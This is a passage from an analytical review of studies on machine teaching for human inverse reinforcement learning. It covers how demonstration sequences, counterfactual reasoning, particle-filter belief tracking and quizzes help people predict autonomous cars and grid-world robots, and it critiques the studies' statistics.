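P(w* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + ν × (number of manoeuvres shown at least once)

The coefficient ν is 0 at first, so the teacher chooses scenes as before. Once another scene would raise the probability of the true weights by less than a small amount ε, ν becomes 1. A probability can't rise by more than 1, so from then on the teacher always prefers a scene with a new manoeuvre to one without. If several scenes add one, the teacher picks the scene that gives the true weights the highest probability.

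For the follow-up, Huang and colleagues recruited 63 people and kept 53. One new group saw the best approximate model's sequence with coverage added. The other saw eight scenes, one chosen at random for each of the eight manoeuvres. They compared both groups with the earlier group that had seen purely random scenes.

| Sequence | p-value against random scenes |
|---|---|
| Best approximate model | 0.23 |
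| Random scenes with coverage | 0.159 |
| Best approximate model with coverage | 0.049 |

Only the combined method did significantly better than random scenes, and only barely. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is significant only without a correction for multiple comparisons. Correcting for three comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.15.

Huang and colleagues also conclude that coverage and a good learner model work best together, since neither was enough alone. The p-values can't establish this. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn that two effects can be almost the same size even when only one is significant, so researchers have to compare them directly. Huang and colleagues don't report that comparison for the combined method and random scenes with coverage, so the learner model may have added little once people had seen every manoeuvre.

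They also tested the effect of coverage across all four groups together and reported F(1, 107) = 1.82 and p = 0.07, where F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. These numbers are inconsistent, because an F of 1.82 with these degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.18. A t-value of 1.82, from a closely related test, would give 0.07, so they may have printed a t-value as an F. Huang's dissertation repeats both numbers. The effect isn't significant at the 5% level with either p-value.

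The first experiment has a similar oddity. Its test of the distance measures has 163 within-group degrees of freedom, which should be fewer than the number of people analysed, but only 161 remained. Huang and colleagues may have counted the manoeuvre-based group twice, because that model belongs to both the elimination and the probability versions. Double counting wouldn't affect the comparison between the best model and the exact learner.

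The test may also have favoured sequences with full coverage. It included each of the six informative manoeuvres once, so these sequences gave people an example of every kind of correct answer. On a real road, a car might merge in front twenty times for every time it merges behind. Passengers would need to know when it does each, and one clip of each may not be enough to teach them that.

### A learner who also remembers examples

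In the 2019 journal version, Huang and colleagues propose a stronger learner model. Huang explains in the dissertation that this model combines reward inference with memory of similar scenes, on the assumption that people may partly copy what they have seen instead of working out why the car did it.

To predict the car's trajectory in a new scene, the combined model scores each possible trajectory in two ways. First, it infers the reward weights from the clips and calculates how likely the trajectory is under those weights. Second, it compares the trajectory with clips from the same class of scene. This second score is high if the car used the same manoeuvre in one of those clips and followed a similar path, and zero if it never used that manoeuvre in them. (The printed formula measures similarity by the distance between the paths, which would favour dissimilar paths, but Huang's explanation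 shows that similar paths are meant to score higher.) The model then takes the smaller of the two scores for each trajectory and rescales the results.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a passenger has seen the car merge only in front. In a new scene, their estimate of its reward weights gives a 60% chance that it will merge behind and a 40% chance that it will merge in front. Based on the merges they remember, merging behind scores 0 and merging in front scores 1. The model takes the smaller number for each option, 0 for behind and 0.4 for in front, so it predicts that the passenger will expect the car to merge in front, even though their estimate of the reward weights favors merging behind. People made the same mistake after seeing one-sided examples.

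Huang compared the models' predictions with the average confidence that each group gave to each test trajectory. The correlations were 0.34 to 0.40 for reward inference alone, 0.40 for memory alone, and 0.40 to 0.61 for the two combined, depending on the model of reward inference. The worst combination did no better than memory alone, while the best accounted for about 37% of the variation in the averages, compared with at most 16% for either method alone.

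This comparison favours the combined model, because Huang designed it to explain a pattern in the same answers. The model also can't predict the answers of people who have seen no clips from a class of scene, because every trajectory then gets a memory score of zero and the smaller number is always zero. Participants in that position did better than those who had seen only the wrong manoeuvre, so they must have based their answers on something else. Huang suggests that people may first decide which manoeuvre the car will use and then choose among the trajectories for it.

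### Viewers who notice different features

Participants may also have judged the car by different features from those in its reward function. Huang simulated viewers who considered an extra feature that was not in the reward function, and they learned as well as before. But Huang counted them as successful if they learned the right trade-offs between the shared features, whatever weight they gave the extra one. A passenger who wrongly believes that the reward function penalizes turning could pass this test and still be surprised when the car changes lanes.

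Viewers who overlooked a feature learned much less. When they overlooked acceleration, the correct weights for the other four features predicted a different trajectory in half of the scenes the teacher had chosen, and a different manoeuvre in 21%. When they overlooked turning, the figures were 50% and 14%. An exact learner rejects the correct weights as soon as it sees one of these trajectories, so hardly any sequence could teach it. The other viewers no longer always learned best from the sequence chosen for their own model.

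The sequence that had worked best for people, selected using a position-based measure of distance and a tolerance for near misses, was also the most effective for simulated viewers who ignored acceleration. Huang suggests from this that the participants may have overlooked acceleration too. The match is only suggestive, since the same sequence had done well in other simulations. But the explanation is reasonable, because the participants watched the car on video and couldn't feel it brake, whereas they could have in a driving simulator with force feedback.

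## Ordering demonstrations by difficulty and by what people expect

Using as few demonstrations as possible means choosing trajectories that each reveal a lot. For the delivery robot, SCOT might choose a single clip in which the robot takes the two-step detour and declines the four-step one. A person watching has to notice both choices, imagine the route the robot rejected each time, count the extra steps and combine the two limits on the penalty for mud. Two clips with one choice each would give the same information in smaller pieces, but SCOT uses one because it minimises the number of clips.

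In AIhub's *Interview with Mike Lee* (2024), Lee, who worked on this problem as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, recalls that the most informative demonstrations were "overwhelming to people" and led to poor results. The 2021 comparison supports this only weakly. Apart from the lower ratings of informativeness, it found no significant differences in test scores or reported mental effort.

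*Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) distinguishes between a demonstration's information gain and its informativeness. Information gain is the reduction in uncertainty that a model predicts, while informativeness is the reduction that actually occurs in a person. An example that is too hard may have a high information gain but teach very little. Lee's remedy comes from education research. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that students learn best in a "zone of proximal development", on tasks they can manage with help but not alone. Teachers keep students in this zone by scaffolding, breaking a difficult task into steps and withdrawing help as the student improves.

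### Building a sequence of rising difficulty

In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons assume that the demonstrations that tell an exact learner the most are also the hardest for a person to understand. They measure both properties by the size of the demonstration's behaviour equivalence class. If only a few reward functions would make a trajectory optimal, it reveals a lot and should be hard to follow. The teacher builds the lesson backwards:

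1. Run SCOT to find a small set of demonstrations that covers every constraint.
2. If the lesson has room for more, sort all the available demonstrations by the size of their equivalence class. The delivery task has 25,600 of them.
3. Divide the sorted list into groups of similar size, making twice as many groups as there are places left to fill.
4. Take one demonstration from every other group, so that no two in a row carry almost the same amount of information.
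5. Reverse the order, so that the lesson opens with the least informative demonstration and ends with SCOT's.

SCOT's demonstrations come last even if one of them looks easy by this measure. For example, the declined four-step detour sets only an upper limit on the penalty for mud, so its equivalence class is large, but showing it early would make a declined six-step detour redundant. The measure doesn't account for this redundancy because it scores each demonstration in isolation, so even a repeat of the same clip would get its full score again.

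The measure also failed for demonstrations in which the agent gave up. In the 2021 tasks, the agent could exit at once if the penalties for finishing the job would outweigh the reward. These demonstrations were consistent with about half of all possible weights, so they counted as easy, but people in pilot tests found them hard to understand. Lee suggests that people look for the best way to complete a task and don't ask whether the agent should complete it at all. To make sense of an exit, they have to find the best route and then compare it with quitting. For their experiment, the researchers therefore filtered the algorithm's output by hand, for instance to remove lessons that opened with exits, and kept three good examples of each kind of sequence.

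### Simple maps and visible patterns

An exact learner uses only the constraints that a demonstration implies, but a person also has to interpret the scene it shows. A patch of mud far from the robot's route doesn't affect the constraints, yet a viewer may think the robot is avoiding it. Lee, Admoni and Simmons cite psychological research that found that people prefer explanations with fewer causes, and that explaining can hinder learning when it leads people to a false pattern.

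When several demonstrations could fill the same place in the sequence, their teacher applies two visual criteria. It first looks for the maps most similar to the one next to that place in the sequence. It measures similarity by encoding each map as a string of symbols that records where the objects are, then counting the changes needed to turn one string into the other. Among the most similar maps, it picks the simplest, which in the delivery task is the one with the fewest patches of mud. Ideally, the viewer sees two maps that differ by one patch, and the robot goes straight ahead on one and takes a detour on the other, so the extra patch must be the reason for the detour.

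### Order made no difference, but pictures did

The researchers tested these ideas on 108 people, in addition to the 54 who compared SCOT's examples with easier ones. Everyone learned three grid games. One was the delivery task, in another the agent chose between two goals with different rewards, and in the third it could fetch a skateboard that reduced the penalty for every later step. Abstract shapes replaced the mud and the skateboard so that participants couldn't guess their value. After five demonstrations of a game, participants had to give the best route on two easy, two medium and two hard maps they hadn't seen before.

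The difficulty of these tests was based on the same measure, used in reverse. The narrower the range of reward weights that leads to the correct route, the more precisely a person must know the weights to find it. Across all 162 participants, the share of optimal routes fell from 89% on easy tests to 68% on medium and 36% on hard ones, and people's confidence fell too. The size of the equivalence class therefore predicts how hard a route is to work out, even though it is a poor guide to how much people learn from watching one.

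To test whether order mattered, the researchers showed one group the rising sequence and another group the same demonstrations in reverse. Both groups gave optimal routes in 89% of the easy tests and 69% of the medium ones. With 36 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, but the results showed no sign of a smaller one either.

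Another group saw only highly informative demonstrations. On the hard tests, 46% of its routes were optimal, compared with 34% for the group that saw the rising sequence (p = 0.05). It did slightly worse on the easy and medium tests, but not significantly. So people did best on the kind of problem they had watched. They may have understood the finer trade-offs better, or remembered similar maps and copied the routes.

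The visual criteria had a clearer effect. People who saw simple, similar maps gave optimal routes in 45% of the hard tests, compared with 31% for the rest (p < 0.001). That is almost one more correct answer per person over six hard tests. Scores on easy and medium tests didn't differ significantly. However, the comparison group saw maps chosen to be as cluttered and as unlike each other as possible, so the benefit over ordinary maps is probably smaller. The study also varied simplicity and similarity together, so it can't show which of them helped.

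Surprisingly, the people who saw the simple, similar maps found the demonstrations more puzzling and reported more mental effort. They couldn't rewatch a demonstration after moving on, and some mistook two similar maps for the same one, so the agent seemed to them to have behaved differently in identical situations. In their next study, the researchers let people replay earlier demonstrations.

When Lee later analysed each game separately, both effects on hard tests were significant only in the skateboard game, where 62% of routes were optimal with the simple, similar maps and 33% without them. Lee considers this game harder because its choices are less local. Viewers can judge a detour round mud from the area around the mud, but to judge whether the skateboard is worth fetching, they need to work out the distance to it and then from there to the goal. Visual help may matter most when the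 reasoning is hard, although Lee looked for this pattern only after finding strong differences between games in a later study.

### Measuring information against the viewer's expectations

The rising sequence depended on a measure of information that may not match how people think. Like SCOT, the 2021 teacher compared the agent's route only with alternatives that branch off from it with a single different action. With seven actions available, a route of ten actions has 60 such alternatives. A person won't go through them all, so the measure can include conclusions that viewers never draw.

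It can also miss the only alternative the viewer has in mind. Suppose a strip of mud five patches wide lies across the delivery robot's path. The robot crosses it in the middle, through a single patch, because going round would take six extra steps. If it took one step to the side and then followed its own policy, it would still cross the mud. Comparing these two routes shows only that extra steps are worth avoiding. But a viewer who thought the penalty for each patch was 10 points would have expected the robot to go round the mud, and now learns that the penalty is at most 6.

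In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons therefore compare the agent's route with the counterfactual trajectory, the one the viewer would have expected. The constraint has the same form as before, with the expected route as the alternative. The teacher chooses each demonstration as follows:

1. Start with the region of reward weights that the viewer may believe in. In the experiment, this was every set of weights that gives steps a penalty.
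2. Draw a sample of weights from the region. For each one, plan the best route on every available map.
3. Compare these routes with the agent's real route on the same map, and collect the constraints.
4. Divide the size of the region before the demonstration by its size afterwards, and show the demonstration with the highest ratio.
5. Cut the region down, draw a new sample and repeat until no demonstration would shrink it further.

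Suppose a viewer has seen the delivery robot take the two-step detour. If the robot then declined a four-step detour, this would surprise anyone who thinks the penalty for mud is more than 4, and the demonstration has a ratio of 2.1. If it declined a six-step detour, this would surprise only those who think the penalty is more than 6, and the ratio is about 1.6, so the teacher shows the four-step case. With three or more features, the region can be long and narrow. The difference in area would undervalue a demonstration that shortens such a region, even if it taught the viewer a lot about one feature, so the researchers use the ratio.

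This rule doesn't ensure that the lesson starts with easy demonstrations, because the teacher always picks the one expected to change the viewer's beliefs the most. The researchers added a separate form of scaffolding that introduces the reward features gradually. The viewer first sees how the robot trades off mud against steps, then recharging against steps, and finally all three together. Until the last stage, the teacher holds back any demonstration that would reveal something about the missing feature. The teacher starts with two features because a weight is meaningful only relative to another weight.

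The 2022 method also measures test difficulty differently. It counts only the weights that the viewer currently believes possible, and a test is hard if few of them give the right route. Suppose a viewer has to predict that the robot will not take a six-step detour around mud. If they know only that mud and steps both carry penalties, almost 90% of the weights they consider possible give the right answer. But a viewer who has concluded that the robot will take almost any detour to avoid mud will get it wrong.

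### The 2022 experiment

Lee, Admoni and Simmons recruited 216 people and analysed the answers of 212. They kept the delivery and skateboard games, replaced the two-goal game with one that had two kinds of costly tile, and removed the option to exit. Participants saw five demonstrations in the delivery and tile games and seven in the skateboard game, then took six tests in each. Half of them had a teacher that used counterfactual trajectories, and the rest had the 2021 teacher. Within each half, some participants were shown the features gradually and others all at once. In every game, an exact learner would have the same remaining uncertainty after any of the four sequences, and so would in theory learn the same amount from each.

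| Alternatives the teacher considered | Features introduced | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One different action | All at once | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One different action | Gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| What the viewer expects | All at once | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| What the viewer expects | Gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Overall, the counterfactual method did not significantly change the average share of optimal routes (p = 0.49). It raised the share on hard tests from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048) but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002). Each change amounts to less than half a test per person. People also reported more mental effort with the counterfactual method and replayed the demonstrations slightly more often.

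In Lee's later analysis, these effects too were significant only in the skateboard game, where they were much larger. The counterfactual method raised the share of optimal routes from 27% to 49% on hard tests but lowered it from 77% to 59% on easy ones.

The new measure of test difficulty again worked well, with participants scoring 86%, 71% and 40% on easy, medium and hard tests. This doesn't show that it can predict what a particular person will find hard, because the researchers assumed that every participant had the same knowledge of which features carried a reward and which a penalty. The 2021 measure, which ignores participants' beliefs, did about as well.

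### Whether the lesson moved too fast

Lee and colleagues later described the 2022 result as better performance on concepts that came late in the lesson and worse performance on those that came early. They suggest that the lesson moved on from the early concepts too quickly, without checking whether people had understood them. The experiment itself compared easy tests with hard ones, not early concepts with late ones. The link is Lee's observation that the information needed for easy tests appeared in earlier demonstrations and the information for hard tests in later ones. (One passage of the thesis has this the wrong way round.)

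The results for the four groups give this explanation some support. The whole drop on easy tests came from the group that had the counterfactual teacher and saw all the features at once. That group scored 75%, significantly lower than every other group. When the same teacher introduced the features gradually, people scored 91% on easy tests and did at least as well as any other group on hard ones. Introducing features gradually seems to have mattered a great deal with the counterfactual teacher, although the 2022 paper, which averages over both teachers, concludes that it had no effect.

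The comparison is slightly confounded. To keep the number of demonstrations equal, the researchers had the teacher in the weakest group choose demonstrations with 70% of the maximum information gain in two of the three games. This should have slowed the lesson, so it is unlikely to explain why people missed the early material.

Lee also offers a rival explanation, that people remembered the last demonstrations best and reproduced them. Someone who had worked out the reward weights precisely enough for the hard tests should have found the easy ones simple, so doing better on the hard tests and worse on the easy ones looks more like copying. If people were copying, slowing down the early part of the lesson while keeping the same last demonstrations wouldn't help much.

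Lee and colleagues (2024) partly tested the effect of pacing by adding questions and corrections during the lesson. Average regret fell from 0.42 to 0.24, even though the median number of demonstrations and tests stayed the same. But participants also got feedback and practice, so the improvement can't be attributed to better pacing alone.

A more direct test would ask people about the early concepts right after the demonstrations that teach them, and again at the end. If they fail the first time, the lesson was too fast. If they pass and then fail later, they have forgotten the concepts or the later demonstrations have displaced them. A second experiment could add two examples to the early part of the lesson for one group and to the late part for another, which would vary the pace while keeping both lessons the same length. Researchers would also need to swap the order of the features, because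 easy material always came first in the 2022 study. The hard tests would need to use maps that look nothing like the last demonstrations, so that people couldn't pass by copying a remembered route.

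## Adapting the demonstrations to one person's beliefs

Most of the teachers described so far choose the whole sequence of demonstrations before the lesson begins. If a viewer misunderstands the second demonstration, the third still builds on the second. This may be why the teacher in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* raised scores on hard tests but lowered them on easy ones. Partway through the lesson, a teacher can instead ask the viewer to predict the agent's behaviour, use the answer to revise its estimate of what they believe, and choose the next demonstration based on that estimate.

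### Tracking beliefs with a particle filter

A model that treats the viewer as an exact learner can't represent answers that contradict what the viewer has just seen. The two-step detour shows that the penalty for mud is at least 2, but in a later test the viewer might send the robot through a patch of mud to save two steps, as though the penalty were at most 2. Only a penalty of exactly 2 satisfies both constraints, so the model would infer that the viewer believes in that value.

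Lee and colleagues therefore model the viewer with a particle filter. Each particle is one set of reward weights that the viewer might believe in, together with a probability. The weights have length 1, so with three reward features the particles lie on the surface of a sphere, and each constraint divides the sphere into two halves. Particles on the side that fits the constraint all count as equally valid. On the other side, the probability falls exponentially with distance from the boundary:

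new probability ∝ old probability × exp(κ μ · x)

Here x is the particle's set of weights, and μ is the direction from the centre of the sphere to the middle of the consistent side. The product μ · x is 0 at the boundary and −1 at the point farthest from the consistent side. The parameter κ sets how much the viewer learns from each constraint, and at κ = 0 they learn nothing. Lee set it to 2 after trial and error. Even the farthest particle then keeps about 14% of its probability relative to the consistent ones, so no single constraint can eliminate a belief.

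A demonstration can produce several constraints, one for each route that the viewer may have expected instead. A wrong answer in a test produces one constraint, found by comparing the viewer's route with the robot's. Narayan explains that the constraints from a demonstration represent what the viewer should have learned, while those from a test represent what they have shown they know.

The table shows this rule applied to a viewer who thinks crossing a patch of mud may lose the robot 1, 3 or 5 points, with one constraint at each stage. The robot takes a two-step detour and then does not take a four-step one. In a test afterwards, the viewer wrongly sends the robot through mud to save two steps.

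| Cost of mud | At the start | After the two-step detour | After the declined four-step detour | After the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The declined four-step detour hardly lowers the probability of a cost of 5, because the filter measures distance as an angle. When the weights are scaled to length 1, a cost of 5 is 7 degrees from a cost of 3, whereas a cost of 1 is 27 degrees from it. The softmax learner compares rewards instead, and after the same two demonstrations it assigns equally low probabilities to costs of 1 and 5.

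The wrong answer changes the estimate less than it should. A viewer who believed that the penalty for mud was 3 would have taken the detour, but 3 is still the most probable belief after the viewer didn't take it. The rule treats an answer and a demonstration as equally strong evidence, although the answer is a direct measurement of the viewer's belief and the demonstration is only a basis for predicting it. A larger κ for test answers would help.

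After several updates, a few particles may hold almost all the probability, so the filter describes the viewer's likely beliefs in too little detail. To detect this, the filter computes the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. This is 4 for four equally probable particles, but only 1.9 if their probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. When it falls below a threshold, the filter resamples by drawing a new set of particles, mostly copies of the probable ones, and adding a little random noise so that the copies differ.

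The filter can also converge on the wrong belief. If a viewer's answer then contradicts nearly all the particles, too few particles elsewhere can gain probability, so the estimate can't move far. When the total probability before rescaling drops below a threshold, the filter resets by scattering new particles, mainly over the side of the sphere that fits the answer. Lee took this idea from work on the "kidnapped robot problem", in which a robot has to find its position again after someone moves it without signalling the move.

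To choose a demonstration, the teacher draws 25 particles that are far apart, since neighbouring beliefs lead to similar expectations. It works out the route each particle predicts, then looks for a map on which the robot's real route would correct those predictions. Planning so many routes during a lesson would take too long, so Lee computed the best behaviour for 2,500 points on the sphere in advance and matched each particle to the nearest one.

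### One cycle of teaching

Lee and colleagues break the reward function down into constraints, such as "mud costs at least twice as much as a step", and group related constraints into lessons that introduce the features gradually, as in their 2022 study. A lesson about mud might go like this:

1. The robot takes a two-step detour to avoid mud and then, on the next map, declines a four-step one.
2. The viewer predicts the robot's route on a new map. It looks unlike the first two and contains distracting objects, so copying a remembered route is difficult.
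3. The viewer gives a wrong answer. The teacher shows the correct route next to theirs, works out which constraint they missed, and updates the particle filter.
4. The robot demonstrates the missed constraint on a simple, uncluttered map. This is the remedial example.
5. The viewer takes another test of the same constraint. If they pass, the next lesson begins. If they fail, the teacher stops giving demonstrations and continues with tests and corrections until they answer correctly.

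The last step relies on the testing effect, a finding from education research that people learn more if they spend part of their study time answering questions.

A wrong answer identifies the constraint that the teacher should go back to, and the particle filter, which also uses the viewer's answers, helps pick the map on which to demonstrate it. A much simpler teacher could go back to the missed constraint without modelling the viewer's beliefs. The filter could also be more personal, because κ is the same for everyone, however quickly they learn.

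### Whether the loop improved predictions

Lee and colleagues tested the loop on the delivery and skateboard games. They recruited 206 people online and analysed the answers of 204, with 68 in each of three groups. The first group saw only demonstrations, which the teacher had chosen in advance. The second also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct route after a wrong answer. The third went through the full loop, with remedial examples and further tests. The median number of demonstrations and tests combined was the same in every group, 11 for delivery and 22 for skateboard, so tests took the place of some demonstrations. Everyone then predicted the robot's route on six new maps in each game.

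| Group | Regret in delivery | Regret in skateboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.210 | 0.624 | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and feedback | 0.162 | 0.412 | 0.29 |
| Full loop | 0.160 | 0.328 | 0.24 |

Average regret was 43% lower with the full loop than with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). Most of the difference came from the skateboard game, which participants found harder. The difference was also significant in that game alone (p = 0.014).

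These numbers are easier to interpret in steps. By Lee's weights, a wasted step reduces the reward by 0.21 in the delivery game, and a wasted step on foot reduces it by 0.72 in the skateboard game. In delivery, people who saw only demonstrations lost the equivalent of about one step per test, and people in the full loop lost three-quarters of a step. In skateboard, the loss fell from almost 0.9 of a step to less than half a step. The skateboard game dominates the average because the same mistake counts for over three times as much there, but its proportional improvement was also larger, at 47% compared with 24% for delivery.

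The p-value overstates the evidence for the full loop because Lee tried two analyses, which gave two chances of a significant result. Lee first compared the share of optimal routes, as in the earlier studies, and found no significant differences. Lee then compared regret because it is more finely graded. That choice is sensible, since regret distinguishes a near miss from a serious mistake and the study's stated measure was the reward of each person's route.

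The researchers also ran the full-loop group first, because they needed to know how many demonstrations and tests it would use before they could match the other groups to it, so they couldn't randomly assign people to all three groups. Matching the medians doesn't guarantee equal amounts of teaching. The full loop continues until a person answers correctly, so people who struggled received extra teaching, and the group's average may have been higher than its median.

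Tests and feedback may account for most of the improvement. The group that received them but no remedial examples showed about three-quarters of the full loop's reduction in regret, and in the delivery game its regret was nearly the same as the full loop's. This group didn't differ significantly from either of the other two, so it's unclear from the study how much the remedial examples added. Given the variation implied by the reported statistics, researchers would need more than 1,000 people per group to reliably detect a difference as small as the one between this group and the full loop.

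People rated their own understanding of the robot similarly in all three groups (p = 0.41), including the group that had the full loop. In the skateboard game, people who had tests and feedback but no remedial examples rated the lesson less usable than people who saw only demonstrations (2.64 out of 5 compared with 3.21, p = 0.006). Several of them asked for more demonstrations. Lee and colleagues suggest that people find it frustrating to discover a gap in their understanding and then get no help with it.

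Lee also asked participants to estimate the reward weights, and counted how many got the signs right, that is, which features earned a reward and which a penalty. Only 52% to 59% did, depending on the group and the game. In delivery, it was 52% after demonstrations alone and 59% after the full loop. In skateboard, it was about 54% in both groups, although regret fell most in that game. The full loop evidently helped people predict routes in skateboard without making them better at identifying the signs.

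Telling people the weights worked much worse than teaching them through the full loop. In a follow-up study, Lee gave one group a bar chart of the weights and kept the numbers on the screen throughout the tests. That group's average regret was 0.66, compared with 0.24 for people who went through the full loop and 0.22 for people who had both. Yet people who had only the numbers rated their understanding at 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for those in the full loop. A teacher therefore can't rely on viewers to report when they have learned enough.

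The comparison doesn't isolate the value of demonstrations, because people who had only the numbers also had no practice predicting routes. The full-loop results are identical in the two studies, so Lee probably reused the same 68 people for the comparison.

### Estimating beliefs from quizzes

Qian and colleagues developed another way to adapt a lesson, called Personalized Policy Summarization. It estimates the probability a viewer gives to each policy on a list, instead of estimating reward weights. One of their test robots carries out four rescue tasks in a fixed order: putting out a fire, clearing debris, delivering a first-aid kit and collecting medicine. The viewer knows the tasks but not the order, so there are 24 candidate policies.

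The teacher estimates the viewer's belief by showing them the robot in some state and asking what it will do next. The teacher picks the state that should leave the least uncertainty, measured as entropy in bits, about which policy the viewer has in mind. With 24 equally likely policies, the entropy is 4.6 bits. If all four tasks remain and each lies in a different direction, the viewer's answer shows which task they expect the robot to do first, leaving 6 policies and 2.6 bits. If only one task remains, every policy leads to the same move, so the answer reveals nothing.

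In the experiments, a quiz had three or four such questions. The method assumes that the viewer picks one policy at the start of a quiz, with probability proportional to their belief in it, and uses it to answer every question. After the quiz, the teacher finds the policy that best explains the answers.

One quiz doesn't reveal the viewer's whole belief, since they may also consider other policies possible. The teacher represents its uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability to every possible way of dividing belief among the candidates. With the settings that Qian and colleagues used, the update becomes simple:

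- for the policy that best explains the answers, new belief = (2 × old belief + 1) / 3
- for every other policy, new belief = (2 × old belief) / 3

If three quizzes in a row point to the same rescue policy, the viewer's estimated belief in it rises from 0.04 to 0.36, then 0.57, then 0.72. Each increase would be the same whether that policy beat the other candidates narrowly or decisively, so the method discards useful information when the candidates are similar.

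The teacher also allows for the possibility that an example doesn't get through. It predicts the viewer's belief after an example as

p × (belief after applying Bayes' rule) + (1 − p) × (belief before the example)

where p is the probability that the viewer understood. Suppose an example would raise an attentive viewer's belief in the true policy from 0.25 to 0.50. With p = 0.5, the teacher expects it to reach only 0.375. The value of p starts at 0.5 and then equals the share of quiz questions that the viewer has answered correctly so far. This is a crude measure of understanding, because someone can follow every example and still fail questions about behaviour that the examples haven't covered.

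The teacher uses these estimates to greedily choose examples that raise the viewer's belief in the robot's true policy. Qian and Unhelkar's earlier system used tree search, but greedy search is fast enough to run while the viewer waits.

### How well the quizzes recovered beliefs

Qian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated viewers whose beliefs they had set, and it gave an acceptable estimate after about three quizzes. They then tried it on 33 people online. They described the robot's behaviour to each person in words, gave them three quizzes, and checked whether the method identified the policy described.

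| Task | Candidate policies | Described policy identified | Very similar policy identified | Quiz answers that fitted the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 24 | 12 of 33 people | 7 of 33 | 9.1 of 12 |
| Navigation | 32 | 2 of 33 people | 12 of 33 | 6.0 of 12 |

Random selection would have picked the right policy for about one person in each task, so the method clearly did better than chance in the rescue task but not in the navigation task. The very similar policies are close enough for most purposes, since they choose the same action as the described policy in about 96% of states. If they count as successes, the method succeeded with 19 people in the rescue task and 14 in the navigation task.

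Some of the failures may not be due to the method, because the researchers couldn't know what people really believed. In the navigation task, only half the answers fitted the description, so many participants had probably misunderstood it or weren't paying attention. If someone had a different policy in mind, an accurate method should report that policy. A better check would estimate each person's belief from some of their answers and test whether the estimate predicts the rest.

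### A trial in which everyone took the quizzes

Lee and colleagues' demonstration-only group had neither tests nor feedback, so any benefit of personalized examples was mixed with the effects of tests and feedback. Qian and colleagues avoided this problem in a trial with 30 students, 15 in each group, by giving both groups quizzes and neither group the answers. The groups were supposed to differ only in whether the quiz results influenced the choice of examples.

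All participants first saw the same six examples of a robot's policy and took three quizzes on it, which gave them a shared set of expectations. The researchers then announced that a software update might have changed the robot's behaviour. Some of the participants' expectations were now wrong. They saw three examples of the new policy, took two more quizzes and saw another three examples. In the final test, they predicted single actions and ranked the robot's objectives by priority.

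| Task | Ranking score with standard examples | Ranking score with personal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 70.8% | 86.2% |
| Rescue | 76.9% | 88.5% |

The group with personal examples also predicted single actions better in both tasks. Qian and colleagues call the improvement in the rankings significant, but their text includes no p-value, statistical test or measure of how much scores varied between people. With 15 people in each group, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation or larger. The improvements of 12 and 15 percentage points are encouraging, but readers can't tell how easily they could have arisen by chance.

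The examples in the navigation task varied much more between people when the teacher personalised them. Qian and colleagues attribute the better scores to this variety. The variety confirms that the teacher responded to people's answers, but it doesn't show that each person received the examples that suited them.

### Letting viewers ask for examples

Viewers who know what they don't understand can also adapt the lesson themselves. Qian and Unhelkar's 2022 experiment compared greedy examples, examples people requested, and a mixture of requested and tree-search examples. People made a request by setting up a situation and asking what the robot would do there.

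The mixture led to better predictions than the greedy examples for all three robots. The gap was largest for the recycling robot, at 22 percentage points, but that comparison had only eight people on each side. Based on the reported spread of scores, the gap has a p-value of about 0.02, without correcting for having looked at three robots. Across all the robots, the method had no significant effect on how well people predicted actions (p = 0.17) or ranked the robot's objectives (p = 0.22), but it did affect how they rated the experience (p = 0.049).

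Requests alone worked about as well as the mixture, but three-quarters of participants wanted both kinds of example and wanted to decide the balance themselves. Most participants (92%) rated their own requests as important for learning. One wrote that the teacher's examples made them think of new cases, which they could then test with requests.

Requests also provide feedback. The researchers didn't mark the quiz questions, but a participant who was unsure of an answer could use one of their 25 actions to find out what the robot would do. People who saw only the greedy examples couldn't do this, so the advantage over those examples could come from checking one's own guesses, seeing more relevant situations, or the tree search.

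Viewers can only ask about gaps in their understanding that they are aware of. Someone who is sure that the delivery robot always avoids mud has no reason to ask about a four-step detour. In Lee's follow-up, the people who had only the reward weights were confident and often wrong, and they might not have asked for help. A teacher that tests people can find such mistakes, and requests let people resolve doubts that the tests miss.

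### Separating adaptation from testing and feedback

The groups in the two 2024 studies received different combinations of tests, answers and personal examples.

| Study and group | Took tests during the lesson | Saw the correct answers | Received examples based on their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, demonstrations only | No | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues, tests and feedback | Yes | Yes | No |
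| Lee and colleagues, full loop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qian and colleagues, standard examples | Yes | No | No |
| Qian and colleagues, personal examples | Yes | No | Yes |

Only two comparisons come close to isolating the effect of the last column. In Lee and colleagues' study, regret was 0.29 with tests and feedback and 0.24 with the full loop, but the difference wasn't significant and could be due to the extra tests. Qian and colleagues' comparison is cleaner, but it is small and lacks the statistics needed to judge it. The significant 43% reduction comes from a comparison in which all three columns change at once. Narayan's study of 39 people doesn't test this column, because every group saw the same demonstrations and received feedback.

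A stronger experiment would pair participants and put one member of each pair through the full loop. The other would receive the same demonstrations and tests in the same order, regardless of their answers, with feedback on their own mistakes. Both would see equally varied material and practice the same amount, so a consistent difference between them would come from fitting the examples to the person. A third group could receive remedial examples for the constraint they missed, using a map chosen at random from those that demonstrate it. If this group did as well as the participants in the full loop, the teacher could do without the particle filter.

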